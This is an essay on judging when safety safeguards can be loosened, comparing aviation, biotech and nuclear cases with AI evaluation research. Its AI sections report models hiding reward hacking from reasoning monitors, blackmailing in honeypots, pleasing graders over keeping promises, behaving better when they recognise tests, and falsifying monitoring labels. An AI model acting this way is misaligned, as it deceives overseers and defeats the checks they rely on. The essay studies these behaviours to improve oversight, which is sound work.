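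Extended flights come close to meeting all four criteria, but applying the stated conditions took judgement. A small airline with ten twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, logs 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown gives it a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours. The limit for an engine type on flights beyond 180 minutes is now 0.01. If its engines exactly met that standard, the airline would still have a 52% chance of at least one shutdown in a year, and so of exceeding the limit by chance. The FAA therefore promised not to withdraw an airline's approval on the shutdown rate alone, but to look first for a common cause. This policy is statistically sensible but leaves room for excuses, and airlines were already lobbying to narrow the definition of a shutdown so that fewer events would count.

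The account of the programme's success also comes largely from the agency that ran it, but the main figures are hard to dispute. Before 1985 the FAA thought 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours was the best the industry could achieve, and rates have since fallen to 0.01 or lower. The relaxation gave manufacturers a reason to build better engines, because only aircraft with reliable engines were allowed to fly the shorter routes across the ocean.

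### Recombinant DNA and rules with no way to change them

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it inside bacteria. Some feared that a harmless laboratory bacterium might pick up a cancer virus's genes or cause a new disease. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked colleagues to put off certain experiments, and the following year scientists at an international conference at Asilomar in California proposed stricter laboratory containment for experiments with greater suspected hazards. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the affected American research, made its grants conditional on rules that banned some experiments and required special laboratories or weakened bacteria for others.

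In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Donald Fredrickson calls the hazards of recombinant DNA research "conjectural". He was the NIH's director at the time, and he thought the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. Molecular biologists had written them without enough help from experts on infectious disease, who knew that the usual laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, was unlikely to cause an epidemic.

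In June 1977 the NIH held a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to bring together old and new information on these bacteria. Much of what changed people's minds was therefore already known to science but new to the people who had written the rules. This usefully broadens the first criterion, since an organisation can learn about a hazard by asking a different sort of expert, without running an experiment. It also makes the criterion easier to abuse, because a company that wants a certain answer can look for an expert who will give it.

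Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin ran the most direct experiment, which tested whether bacteria carrying the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, could infect an animal. Mice are very easy to infect with polyoma, so the test was close to a worst case. To establish a baseline, Israel, Chan and colleagues, including Rowe and Martin, first gave mice the viral DNA without its protein coat (*Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, 1979). When injected, the DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than the whole virus, but a thousandth of a microgram or less still infected half of them. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

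The injected mice matter as much as the fed ones because they showed that the DNA was active and that the researchers could detect an infection. Without them, healthy fed mice might only have meant that the test didn't work. In the companion experiments, mice that ate live bacteria carrying the viral DNA also stayed free of infection. The researchers deliberately supplied the hazard, as a developer might in a challenge test of a filter. But they tested only one virus in one species. A bacterium engineered to make a toxin would be a different problem, because it could do harm without passing its DNA to anyone.

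The polyoma work also came late. The looser rules took effect on 2 January 1979, and the baseline study appeared in print that March. The first relaxation must have rested mainly on Falmouth and on later meetings with specialists in viruses and plant diseases, with the mouse experiments supporting the loosening that followed. One reason for the delay was a lawsuit. In May 1977 opponents of the research, who wanted to keep the safeguard, sued to stop the Rowe and Martin study, which could have shown whether the safeguard was needed. The NIH did not win the case until March 1978.

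Independent review was slow and thorough. Fredrickson describes a public hearing in December 1977, after which the NIH altered its proposal. The health department's lawyers then examined the draft, and the department published it in July 1978, allowed 60 days for comments and held another hearing under its general counsel. The NIH went through 170 letters. At the end, the department gave the public more seats on the NIH's advisory committee and took over appointing the committee's members. Fredrickson was plainly tired of the process by then, and he was defending his own decision in this account. But the outsiders did change the result, which is better evidence that the review was independent than their presence at a hearing.

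The case completely fails the requirement that the conditions for relaxing rules be stated in advance. The 1976 guidelines included a promise of frequent revision but no procedure for it, and nobody had written down what finding would justify relaxing the rules for a given experiment. The rules were practically frozen for two and a half years while the science advanced. Critics who could not easily fault the biology attacked the process instead, and Fredrickson admits that the NIH had given them the opportunity. The 1979 version included a way to change the rules step by step, and even to abolish them. No epidemic has come from the exempted K-12 experiments since.

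Reversibility is harder to score because the NIH could tighten its guidelines again at any time, but no one could recall a germ that had escaped and begun to spread. Tighter guidelines would have helped prevent only later accidents. The relaxation was safe because, on the evidence, such an outbreak was very unlikely.

### A written rule for relaxing nuclear safeguards

By the 1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced a general version of the NIH's problem. Its rules for power plants had grown up over decades, and some of them cost a great deal while preventing very little. Plant owners could now estimate the risk of an accident by probabilistic risk assessment, which works out the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could lead to one and adds up their probabilities. In 1995 the commission said it wanted to use this method partly to reduce "unnecessary conservatism".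 The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment In Risk-Informed Decisions* (1998), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, set out how an owner could justify a change to the conditions of its licence. The current version, the NRC's 2018 revision of the same guide, has five principles:

1. The change meets current regulations, unless the owner is openly asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to disaster.
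3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small.
5. The owner monitors the effects of the change.

The fourth principle comes with numbers for two events: damage to the reactor core, and a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get to safety.

| NRC's position | Added risk of core damage, per reactor per year | Added risk of a large early release, per reactor per year |
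|---|---|---|
| Will consider the change, normally without a figure for total risk | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Will consider it only if the plant's total risk is low enough | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000, with a total below 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, with a total below 1 in 100,000 |
| Would not normally consider it | Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1,000,000 |

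Of the documents in these cases, this one comes closest to stating a general condition for loosening safeguards. The NRC also expects decisions to take account of the cumulative effect of earlier changes, because small increases can add up to a large one. Fifty changes that each added 0.9 in a million would all fall in the easiest category, but together they would add 45 in a million, four and a half times the largest increase that the NRC would normally consider at once.

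Reviewers judge whether a change erodes margins or layers of defence by comparing it with the plant's existing licence conditions, which already include every relaxation approved so far. The baseline can therefore shift as more relaxations are approved, a weakness NASA's engineers would have recognised. The fixed cap on total risk offers some protection against a long series of relaxations, provided that the estimate of total risk is sound.

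The guide limits the weight given to that estimate because defence in depth is meant to cover hazards that nobody has thought of, which the calculation can't include. The NRC chose a narrower policy than letting owners drop everything not strictly needed for adequate protection, because new safety problems kept turning up even in a mature industry. It also put the burden of proof on the owner who wants the change, and told owners to look for requirements that should be stricter as well as ones to remove. An owner must consider why each affected requirement exists. AI developers could easily adopt this last rule, and it would probably help them more than it appears to, since they sometimes inherit filters from staff who have left.

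The numbers would be much harder to copy. Pumps and valves have failure records going back decades, and engineers know roughly how their failures combine. Nobody can calculate to within a factor of ten how much a looser filter on a language model adds to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, let alone compare that increase with a limit of one in a million.

### Davis-Besse: the inspection that could wait

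In 2001 the NRC made a bad decision despite a good rule on paper. Early that year, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in nozzles that pass through the reactor head, the thick steel lid of the vessel that holds the core. In August the NRC asked owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their own nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it shut down for refuelling in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency never issued it and instead agreed to a shutdown on 16 February 2002.

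In March, workers discovered that boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten a cavity through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick. The lining held back the pressure of the reactor, although it was not designed to. If it had burst, coolant would have poured out of the vessel, and the plant would have depended on its emergency systems.

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the decision in 2004. It found that the NRC had no guidance on whether to shut a plant down, so its staff borrowed the guidance for licence changes. They did not always follow it, and mostly failed to record how they had applied it. Their estimate of the risk was too low, but still above the level the NRC normally accepted.

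On that finding, the decision failed the fourth principle by the NRC's own calculations. The staff wrote down so little that it is harder to say what they concluded about the other principles, but several were in obvious doubt. The plant's licence allowed no leakage through the walls of the reactor's cooling system, and a cracked nozzle leaks, so the plant may well have been breaking its licence already. The reactor vessel is itself one of the layers in defence in depth, and nobody knew how much of its margin was left. The postponed inspection was also the means of monitoring the plant. The current guide gives vessel inspections as an example of a measure that supports the belief that a vessel is unlikely to fail. An owner who postpones the inspection loses part of the reason for that belief during the period when it has to rely on it.

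The delay probably looked harmless because it was short. It ran from 31 December to 16 February, which is 47 days, or about an eighth of a year. Even if cracked nozzles had raised the risk of core damage by 1 in 10,000 per year, ten times more than the NRC would normally consider, the added risk over 47 days would be only 1.3 in 100,000. A limit on yearly risk was a poor tool for deciding how long a plant could run with a suspected defect, because any sufficiently short delay would look acceptable, and so would the next one.

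The NRC's Inspector General had been harsher in December 2002. He concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, and that it seemed to want nearly absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. That reverses the burden of proof in Regulatory Guide 1.174. Morton Thiokol's engineers faced the same reversal the night before the Challenger launch.

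The NRC was legally independent of FirstEnergy and had the power to refuse. But its independence gave little protection, because it had to rely on the company's account of what earlier inspections had found. In a 2006 settlement, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary paid $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

Hindsight makes the seven-week delay look worse than it was. The acid had been corroding the metal for years, so an inspection in December would have found nearly the same cavity. The cavity therefore does not prove that the delay was reckless. The decision is open to criticism because the staff let the plant keep running when their own estimate exceeded an explicit limit. That criticism would apply equally if workers had opened the reactor in March and found clean metal.

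### The 737 MAX: a small system that grew

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down without pilot input. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Barkett and colleagues trace how the system grew. MCAS was originally a minor feature for rare moments when the nose pointed steeply upwards. During development, Boeing widened the conditions in which it could act and increased how far a single activation could move the horizontal tail, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The software also came to depend on one sensor. At each step somebody assessed the change and found it acceptable. Boeing had strong reasons to keep the steps small. It was competing with a new Airbus and wanted regulators to treat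 the MAX as a variant of the existing 737, which would save its customers the cost of simulator training.

This relaxation is easy to miss because nobody removed a safeguard. Instead, the existing checks became less well matched to the system. Suppose a sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 flying hours. A fleet of 350 aircraft flying eight hours a day would log about a million hours a year and get about ten such readings. Those readings are a nuisance if the software can only move the tail slightly, but each one is an emergency if the software can push the nose down hard and do so again after the pilots correct it. Assessing only how often the sensor fails would not reveal this difference, because the failure rate is the same in both cases. An AI developer makes the same mistake when it approves an agent that can read a database and later relies on that approval to let the agent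 write to it.

Boeing analysed the steps but left out a crucial test. After the crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how crews would cope when a faulty sensor triggered MCAS and set off several other alarms at once. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly.

Barkett and colleagues report that the FAA left much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and that FAA managers overruled some of their own engineers who raised concerns. In their reading, decades of mostly successful cooperation had replaced independent checking. A reviewer's good record with an applicant may therefore mean either that the applicant is careful or that the reviewer has stopped looking.

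The FAA handled extended flights well, but it also approved MCAS, so an agency's approval alone doesn't show an outside reader whether a review was independent. The reader would also have to ask who gathered the data and whether anyone could have said no. For extended flights, the FAA had a count of engine shutdowns across the world fleet, and most shutdowns are hard to hide, whereas for MCAS it had Boeing's description of the software.

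Two FAA decisions from 2018 differ even more sharply in reversibility. In April, the FAA restricted the 787s before any of them had lost both engines. In November, after the first MAX crash, it told airlines to remind pilots of an existing procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Shortly after that crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, according to an analysis that lawmakers released at a congressional hearing a year later. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

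The FAA had the legal power to act on both the 787 and the MAX. The difference was probably how much disruption acting would cause. The FAA counted only 14 affected 787s on the US register, and they could keep flying with shorter diversions. Grounding the MAX would have stopped Boeing's best-selling aircraft from flying. An organisation's willingness to reverse a relaxation when this causes little disruption is therefore weak evidence that it would do so when the disruption would be large.

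### Why disasters are a poor sample

These cases are not a random sample, which limits what they can show about warning signs. Investigators studied Davis-Besse and the MAX because something had gone badly wrong. Barkett and colleagues say that they chose their three disasters for the quality of the records, and that full records of this kind exist only after a failure. Like the shuttle histories, these cases cannot show how often drift ends in disaster.

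A hypothetical example shows how misleading a sample of disasters can be. Suppose organisations relax 1,000 safeguards, of which 900 relaxations are justified and 100 are drift, and that 1% of the justified ones and 20% of the drifting ones end in disaster. Investigators will then study 29 disasters, 20 of which came from drift. Someone who reads all their reports will conclude that about two in three relaxations are drift, when the true share is one in ten. Choosing examples of justified relaxation by their outcome also misleads, though less, because 80 of the 971 relaxations that ended without a disaster were drift.

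The same selection makes ordinary features look like warning signs. Investigators found commercial pressure behind the MAX and concern for the owner's costs at Davis-Besse. But airlines also pressed the FAA to allow longer flights, and biologists were impatient to be rid of the NIH's rules. If four in five relaxations happen under this sort of pressure, investigators will find it in about four in five disasters even if it doesn't make disaster more likely. They can detect this only by comparing the disasters with relaxations that worked, such as the 180-minute limit, and hardly anyone investigates those.

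The evidence also differs in quality. The evidence on Davis-Besse comes from hostile outsiders with legal powers, while the accounts of extended flights and recombinant DNA come from the agencies that made the decisions. If investigators searched the FAA's internal messages from 1985 as thoroughly, they would very likely find engineers who had objected, shortcuts in the paperwork and a manager who put too much weight on the airlines' interests. But they would be reading without a disaster in mind, and Baron and Hershey's experiments suggest that they would judge the same conduct more kindly as a result.

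Academic research doesn't fill the gap. The broadest survey is a 2023 review by Nejc Sedlar and colleagues, which gathered 33 studies of normalization of deviance in high-risk industries. Barkett and colleagues cite it as finding the same dynamics in every industry it covered, including oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. That is good evidence that drift is not peculiar to NASA. But the review collected studies that had already applied the concept, and researchers mostly apply it when they think they are looking at a case. Finding the same dynamics across these studies is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't help distinguish drift from justified relaxation. To estimate a likelihood ratio, researchers would have to ask the same questions about justified relaxations and count how many showed the same signs.

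Such a study could use the requests that nuclear plant owners have been sending the NRC under Regulatory Guide 1.174 since 1998. According to the guide, the data and methods behind decisions should be open to public review. Researchers could draw a random sample of requests, remove everything written after the decision, and have engineers grade each one as justified or not. A second group, who had not seen the grades, could score the same requests on the four criteria. Nuclear plants differ from AI companies in many ways, but the study would at least measure how often justified and unjustified requests pass the criteria, rather than relying on a handful of famous cases.

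### How the four decisions compare

The table scores each relaxation on what the people responsible had available at the time. The scores for extended flights apply to the 120- and 180-minute steps; the 15% extensions would score lower. Four decisions would be too few to settle much even if they had been chosen at random. If both failed cases miss a criterion, as many as 78% of drifting relaxations could still meet it, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

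| Decision | New evidence | Reversibility | Independent review | Conditions stated in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended twin-engine flights, 1985 and 1988 (held up) | Met: counts of engine shutdowns, with their causes | Met: the FAA could withdraw approval, and later restricted some aircraft | Mostly met: the regulator decided, using data from industry | Met: shutdown rates and months of experience |
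| Recombinant DNA guidelines, loosened from 1979 (held up) | Met: advice from infection experts, with mouse experiments following | Partly met: the rules could be tightened, but an escaped germ could not be recalled | Met: hearings and outside lawyers changed the result | Not met: the 1976 rules had no procedure for revision |
| Davis-Besse inspection delay, 2001 (failed) | Not met: no fresh look at the nozzles | Met on paper only: the NRC could close the plant, but without an inspection it could not see the damage | Met in form only: the NRC relied on the company's account | Existed but overridden: the risk estimate exceeded the usual limit |
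| Growth of MCAS on the 737 MAX (failed) | Not met: assessments at each step left out the critical failure | Met on paper only: the aircraft kept flying after the first crash | Not met: Boeing staff did much of the work, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers | Weak: general safety standards, with Boeing staff often judging compliance |

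## Experiments on AI models: when good test results support loosening

The FAA could rely on its count of engine shutdowns because counting them doesn't change how often engines fail. AI models are harder to measure because training can teach a model to pass a particular test without changing how it behaves elsewhere, and some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. A developer that loosens a safeguard after a good test result has new evidence, but a dangerous model might have produced the same result.

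### A penalty that hid cheating

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of trouble such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

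Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent. Meanwhile, solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number grew by the same 26%. It would have left 11 of the first 100 unmentioned, and 46 of the final 126. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, so the count of suspicious words exaggerated the drop even in mentioned shortcuts.

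A developer that tracked only those words would have seen cheating apparently fall by more than half. It could have cited this as new evidence and had fewer people review the model's work while unmentioned shortcuts were quadrupling. We would expect the 61% fall whether training had made the model more honest or less likely to mention its shortcuts, so the fall alone hardly favours either explanation.

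This was a small run that Google did not use for any released model. But in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the first model stop mentioning them. Dragan and Popa cite this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer that cites a fall in visible cheating also needs a measure that does not depend on what the model writes about itself, such as an inspection of the finished code.

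### Training on the test

A developer can also spoil a test by training on cases that resemble it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic with honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave. In one, an AI agent learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and can blackmail him. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

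They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI resists the temptation, but this cut the rate only to 15%. Rewriting the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%. However, training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

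They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. These conversations looked quite unlike the honeypots, but a set about 1/28 the size produced the same improvement on them, and the model also did better in the audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, also generalized. Combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, these documents reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%.

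A honeypot score of 1% was a sign of broader improvement after training on advice, but after training on honeypots it showed mainly that the model had learned to handle honeypots. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios before releasing it. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. An outsider who saw only the two models' blackmail scores could not have known about this difference.

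Anthropic used its own audits to study its own models, mostly small and medium-sized versions of Claude. Kutasov and colleagues also compared many training sets by their honeypot scores. Choosing the training set with the best score is a mild form of training on the test, even if none of the training examples resemble the test. This is another reason to want a separate audit.

### Pleasing the grader

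In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour an automated grader scores highly. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader seems to reward. Both produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right things, so developers cannot tell from a good score which one the model has learned.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other version reversed these preferences. Each copy then got a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models came from early and late stages of an OpenAI o3 training run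 that included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Promises kept if the grader rewards honesty | Promises kept if the grader rewards finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 76% | 60% |
| Late | 91% | 13% |

With more training, the model sided more with the grader. An evaluator who tested it only when it expected a reward for honesty would have seen promise-keeping rise from 76% to 91% and concluded that training had made the model more honest.

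An ordinary test would have caught the problem here, because the late model broke its promise nearly nine times in ten even before it saw any invented documents. A model that had learned that graders usually reward honesty would be a greater concern, because it would pass such a test. The effect also varied between tasks, and Højmark and colleagues measured it mainly in coding. Still, the effect is a good reason to check how a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change, as well as how often it passes.

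### Models that recognise tests

Even this method can fail if the model realises it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues show selected examples in which models, including GPT-5.5, noticed the conflict between grader and user, assumed it was a test and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted.

Models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a total of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. It scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each company's series the newest model did best, so models released since are probably better still. Because the models were asked outright, these scores are closer to an upper limit on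 what they would notice unprompted.

Some models also say, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. The share of tests in which the model said this rose from 20% to 80% during training. When Anthropic suppressed some of the model's internal signals for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, as Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research explains in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Part of the model's good behaviour apparently depended on recognising the test, although suppressing those signals may have had other effects too.

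*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs referred to being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. This refusal makes the evaluator's verdicts on other models more informative.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues examined six models with public weights and found that all of them represented the difference between tests and real use internally. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of it, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code in a slightly different style when they seemed to be in a test. After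 every detected mention of tests was removed from the reasoning, the difference in style was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. As in Google's training run, the models' written output was a poor guide to their behaviour.

It is less clear how much recognising a test matters for safety. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute which found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their safety scores. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Such remarks can also be rare. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026), 11 of 15 models made them at a rate below 5% in every condition.

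Recognizing a test can even make a model look more dangerous than it is. Abdelnabi and Salem note in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that models may agree to harmful requests more readily when they think there will be no real consequences. What the model thinks the test is for also seems to matter. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its abilities than when it thought the user was testing its limits. Developers therefore have to measure the effect of recognition for their own models and tests, rather than subtract a fixed amount from every safety score.

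### What a test result needs before it supports loosening

The most basic requirement is that the developer did not train on the test or close imitations of it. Outsiders can't usually check this, but a developer could name a test before training begins and let someone else hold it. A newly published outside test gives some of the same assurance. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that includes 25 scenarios in which an agent could cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The second figure makes the first more convincing, because it shows that the test can catch a model that cheats. The first round of results may be the most trustworthy, since developers can now train on similar scenarios. Gray Swan ran each variant five times, so the test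 covers fewer different situations than the number of runs suggests.

A second test method should be able to catch problems that the first one misses. Broader audits showed that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in other situations, which more honeypots would not have revealed. Suppressing a model's internal signs that it recognizes a test, or changing its beliefs about the grader, can also expose problems that ordinary tests miss. Outsiders usually can't do either, because both require access to the model's internals or the ability to train it. An independent reviewer who can only send questions to a finished model will therefore struggle to judge a developer's claim that it behaves well when nobody is watching.

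The results also have to come from the model that people will use. Højmark and colleagues found large differences between two stages of the same training run, so a test on an early version may be a poor guide to the final one. Knowing how the last stage of training went isn't enough either. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training at the end could still adopt different values, depending on documents they had been trained on earlier.

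Even a small change of setting can affect how a model behaves. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a honeypot when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Companies that build products on a model often rename it, so a company that wants to drop a human approval step should test its renamed assistant, with its own instructions and tools, before relying on the original developer's scores.

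These demands matter most when loosening a safeguard means trusting the model to behave well, and much less when a technical barrier prevents the harm, as with the agent that has no permission to delete files.

### When AI systems write or grade the evidence

People can't read millions of transcripts, so developers increasingly use AI systems to write test scenarios, grade the answers and draft parts of the safety case (the written argument that a system is safe enough to use). This allows much more testing, but the AI grader may have the same faults as the model it grades.

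Kutasov and colleagues ran into this problem. Claude wrote most of their scenarios, and AI systems filtered the training examples. One filter was the preference model, which scores answers during Claude's ordinary training. The examples it chose improved the new model even less than those that had reduced misbehaviour to 15%. The researchers believe this was because the preference model, like Claude itself at the time, was poor at judging how an AI should act in these situations. If so, it would not have been an independent check on whether to relax a safeguard.

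The wording of the grader's question can also determine the result. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge transcripts from two well-known sets of work tasks. It classed at most 5% as tests when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked where the conversation came from. Both questions sound reasonable, so a developer that chose between them after seeing the answers could report whichever result it preferred. A condition stated in advance should therefore specify the grading model, its exact instructions, and the passing score.

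Researchers often check an AI grader against a person. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the grader and one author agreed on 47 of 50 transcripts. With so few transcripts, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 83%. A grader that is wrong 6% of the time may be accurate enough to tell whether a model misbehaves in 5% or 50% of cases, but it is of little use for showing that the rate has fallen from 2% to 1%, because its errors could easily account for the change.

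Errors can also be deliberate. In one of Anthropic's case studies of frontier models, a model falsified labels meant for AI monitoring. A developer that relies on AI graders should keep the raw transcripts, have people grade a random sample without seeing the AI's verdict, and use a grader from a different model family for at least some of the work. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) includes sections on whether deception could have significantly distorted its evidence. Any safety case that an AI helped to write needs a similar section about the AI's contribution.

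### Why imperfect tests still beat a clean record

A developer could fairly reply that no test will meet all these demands, and that even a flawed test is better evidence than a clean record so far. This is mostly right. A model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching could pass a test, but it may also behave well under monitoring in real use, so a clean record has the same weakness in addition to its others.

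Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of recognising every honeypot and passing them all, and that there are enough honeypots to expose it otherwise. If a safe model almost always passes, then passing them all has a likelihood ratio of about 5 and raises an observer's confidence that the model is safe from 50% to 83%. The likelihood ratio for a clean record of 10,000 uses behind an effective filter is much lower, at 2.7.

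But running more honeypots can't raise the ratio above 5, since a model that recognises all of them would pass a million as easily as a hundred. Passing an audit that uses another method would raise the ratio to 25, and confidence to 96%, if the dangerous model had an independent 20% chance of fooling that method too. Passing the second audit would add no evidence if the same models fool both methods.

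The reply fails when a developer has trained its model on the test. A dangerous model would then pass almost as often as a safe one, but the developer could still publish an impressive score, and people would probably give that score more weight than a year without incidents. A flawed test like this could encourage unjustified relaxation more than having no test would.

Bad results are often easier to interpret than good ones. A model may misbehave in a test because it doubts the scenario is real, but developers have little reason to train a model to fail, and a failure gives them something to investigate. Anthropic changed how it trained later models after its audits of Claude Opus 4 found problems. An outsider deciding how far to trust a developer's good results could start by asking which bad results the developer has published and how it responded to them.

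## Revisions of AI developers' safety policies

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. It is meant to settle in advance how the developer will respond to a worrying test result. Developers revise these frameworks, and outsiders can compare the versions. Barkett and colleagues propose using the timing of revisions to tell learning from normalization of deviance. Revisions should come after new safety information, such as an incident or a test result, if the company is learning, and after competitive events, such as a rival's release, if it is normalizing deviance.

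### What the timing of a revision can show

The proposal grew out of four mechanisms that Barkett and colleagues take from research on organisational failure. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until people who want to stop have to prove that going ahead is dangerous. False assurance from prior success means that people take the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Structural secrecy means that an ordinary division of labour can keep a safety team's findings from the people who decide on a release, even when nobody is hiding them. Independent oversight erodes as regulators and companies get used to working together.

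Timing is a good way to detect production pressure because researchers can check whether a company loosened its policy just after a competitive event, such as a rival's release. It works poorly for false assurance, since a company that loosened its policy because two years had passed without a disaster would be drifting even though no rival's release came just before the change.

Barkett and colleagues admit that the public record doesn't yet show whether the leading AI companies are drifting or adapting under difficult conditions. Safety researchers have left these companies, the companies have revised their policies, and models that do well on benchmarks still misbehave in use, but all of this is consistent with both explanations. Barkett and colleagues therefore call the timing test only a "partial discriminator". Besides a timeline of coded revisions, they want researchers to use testimony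 from former employees such as Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, and to look for agreement between independent accounts. That testimony is valuable, but people who thought the revisions were wise had less reason to resign and speak out.

The study would also need a baseline, because safety findings and competitive events are both frequent in AI. If relevant events of each kind occurred at random, about once every 15 days, a researcher checking the 30 days before a revision would have an 86% chance of seeing at least one safety finding, the same chance of seeing a competitive event, and a 75% chance of seeing both. Most revisions would then seem to fit either theory. Researchers would have to decide beforehand which events count, and compare the weeks before revisions with ordinary weeks.

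### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest revision history and the most disputed revision. The company published the first version in September 2023 and built it on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them as it learned more.

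Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with two lists. One sets out the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do. The other recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

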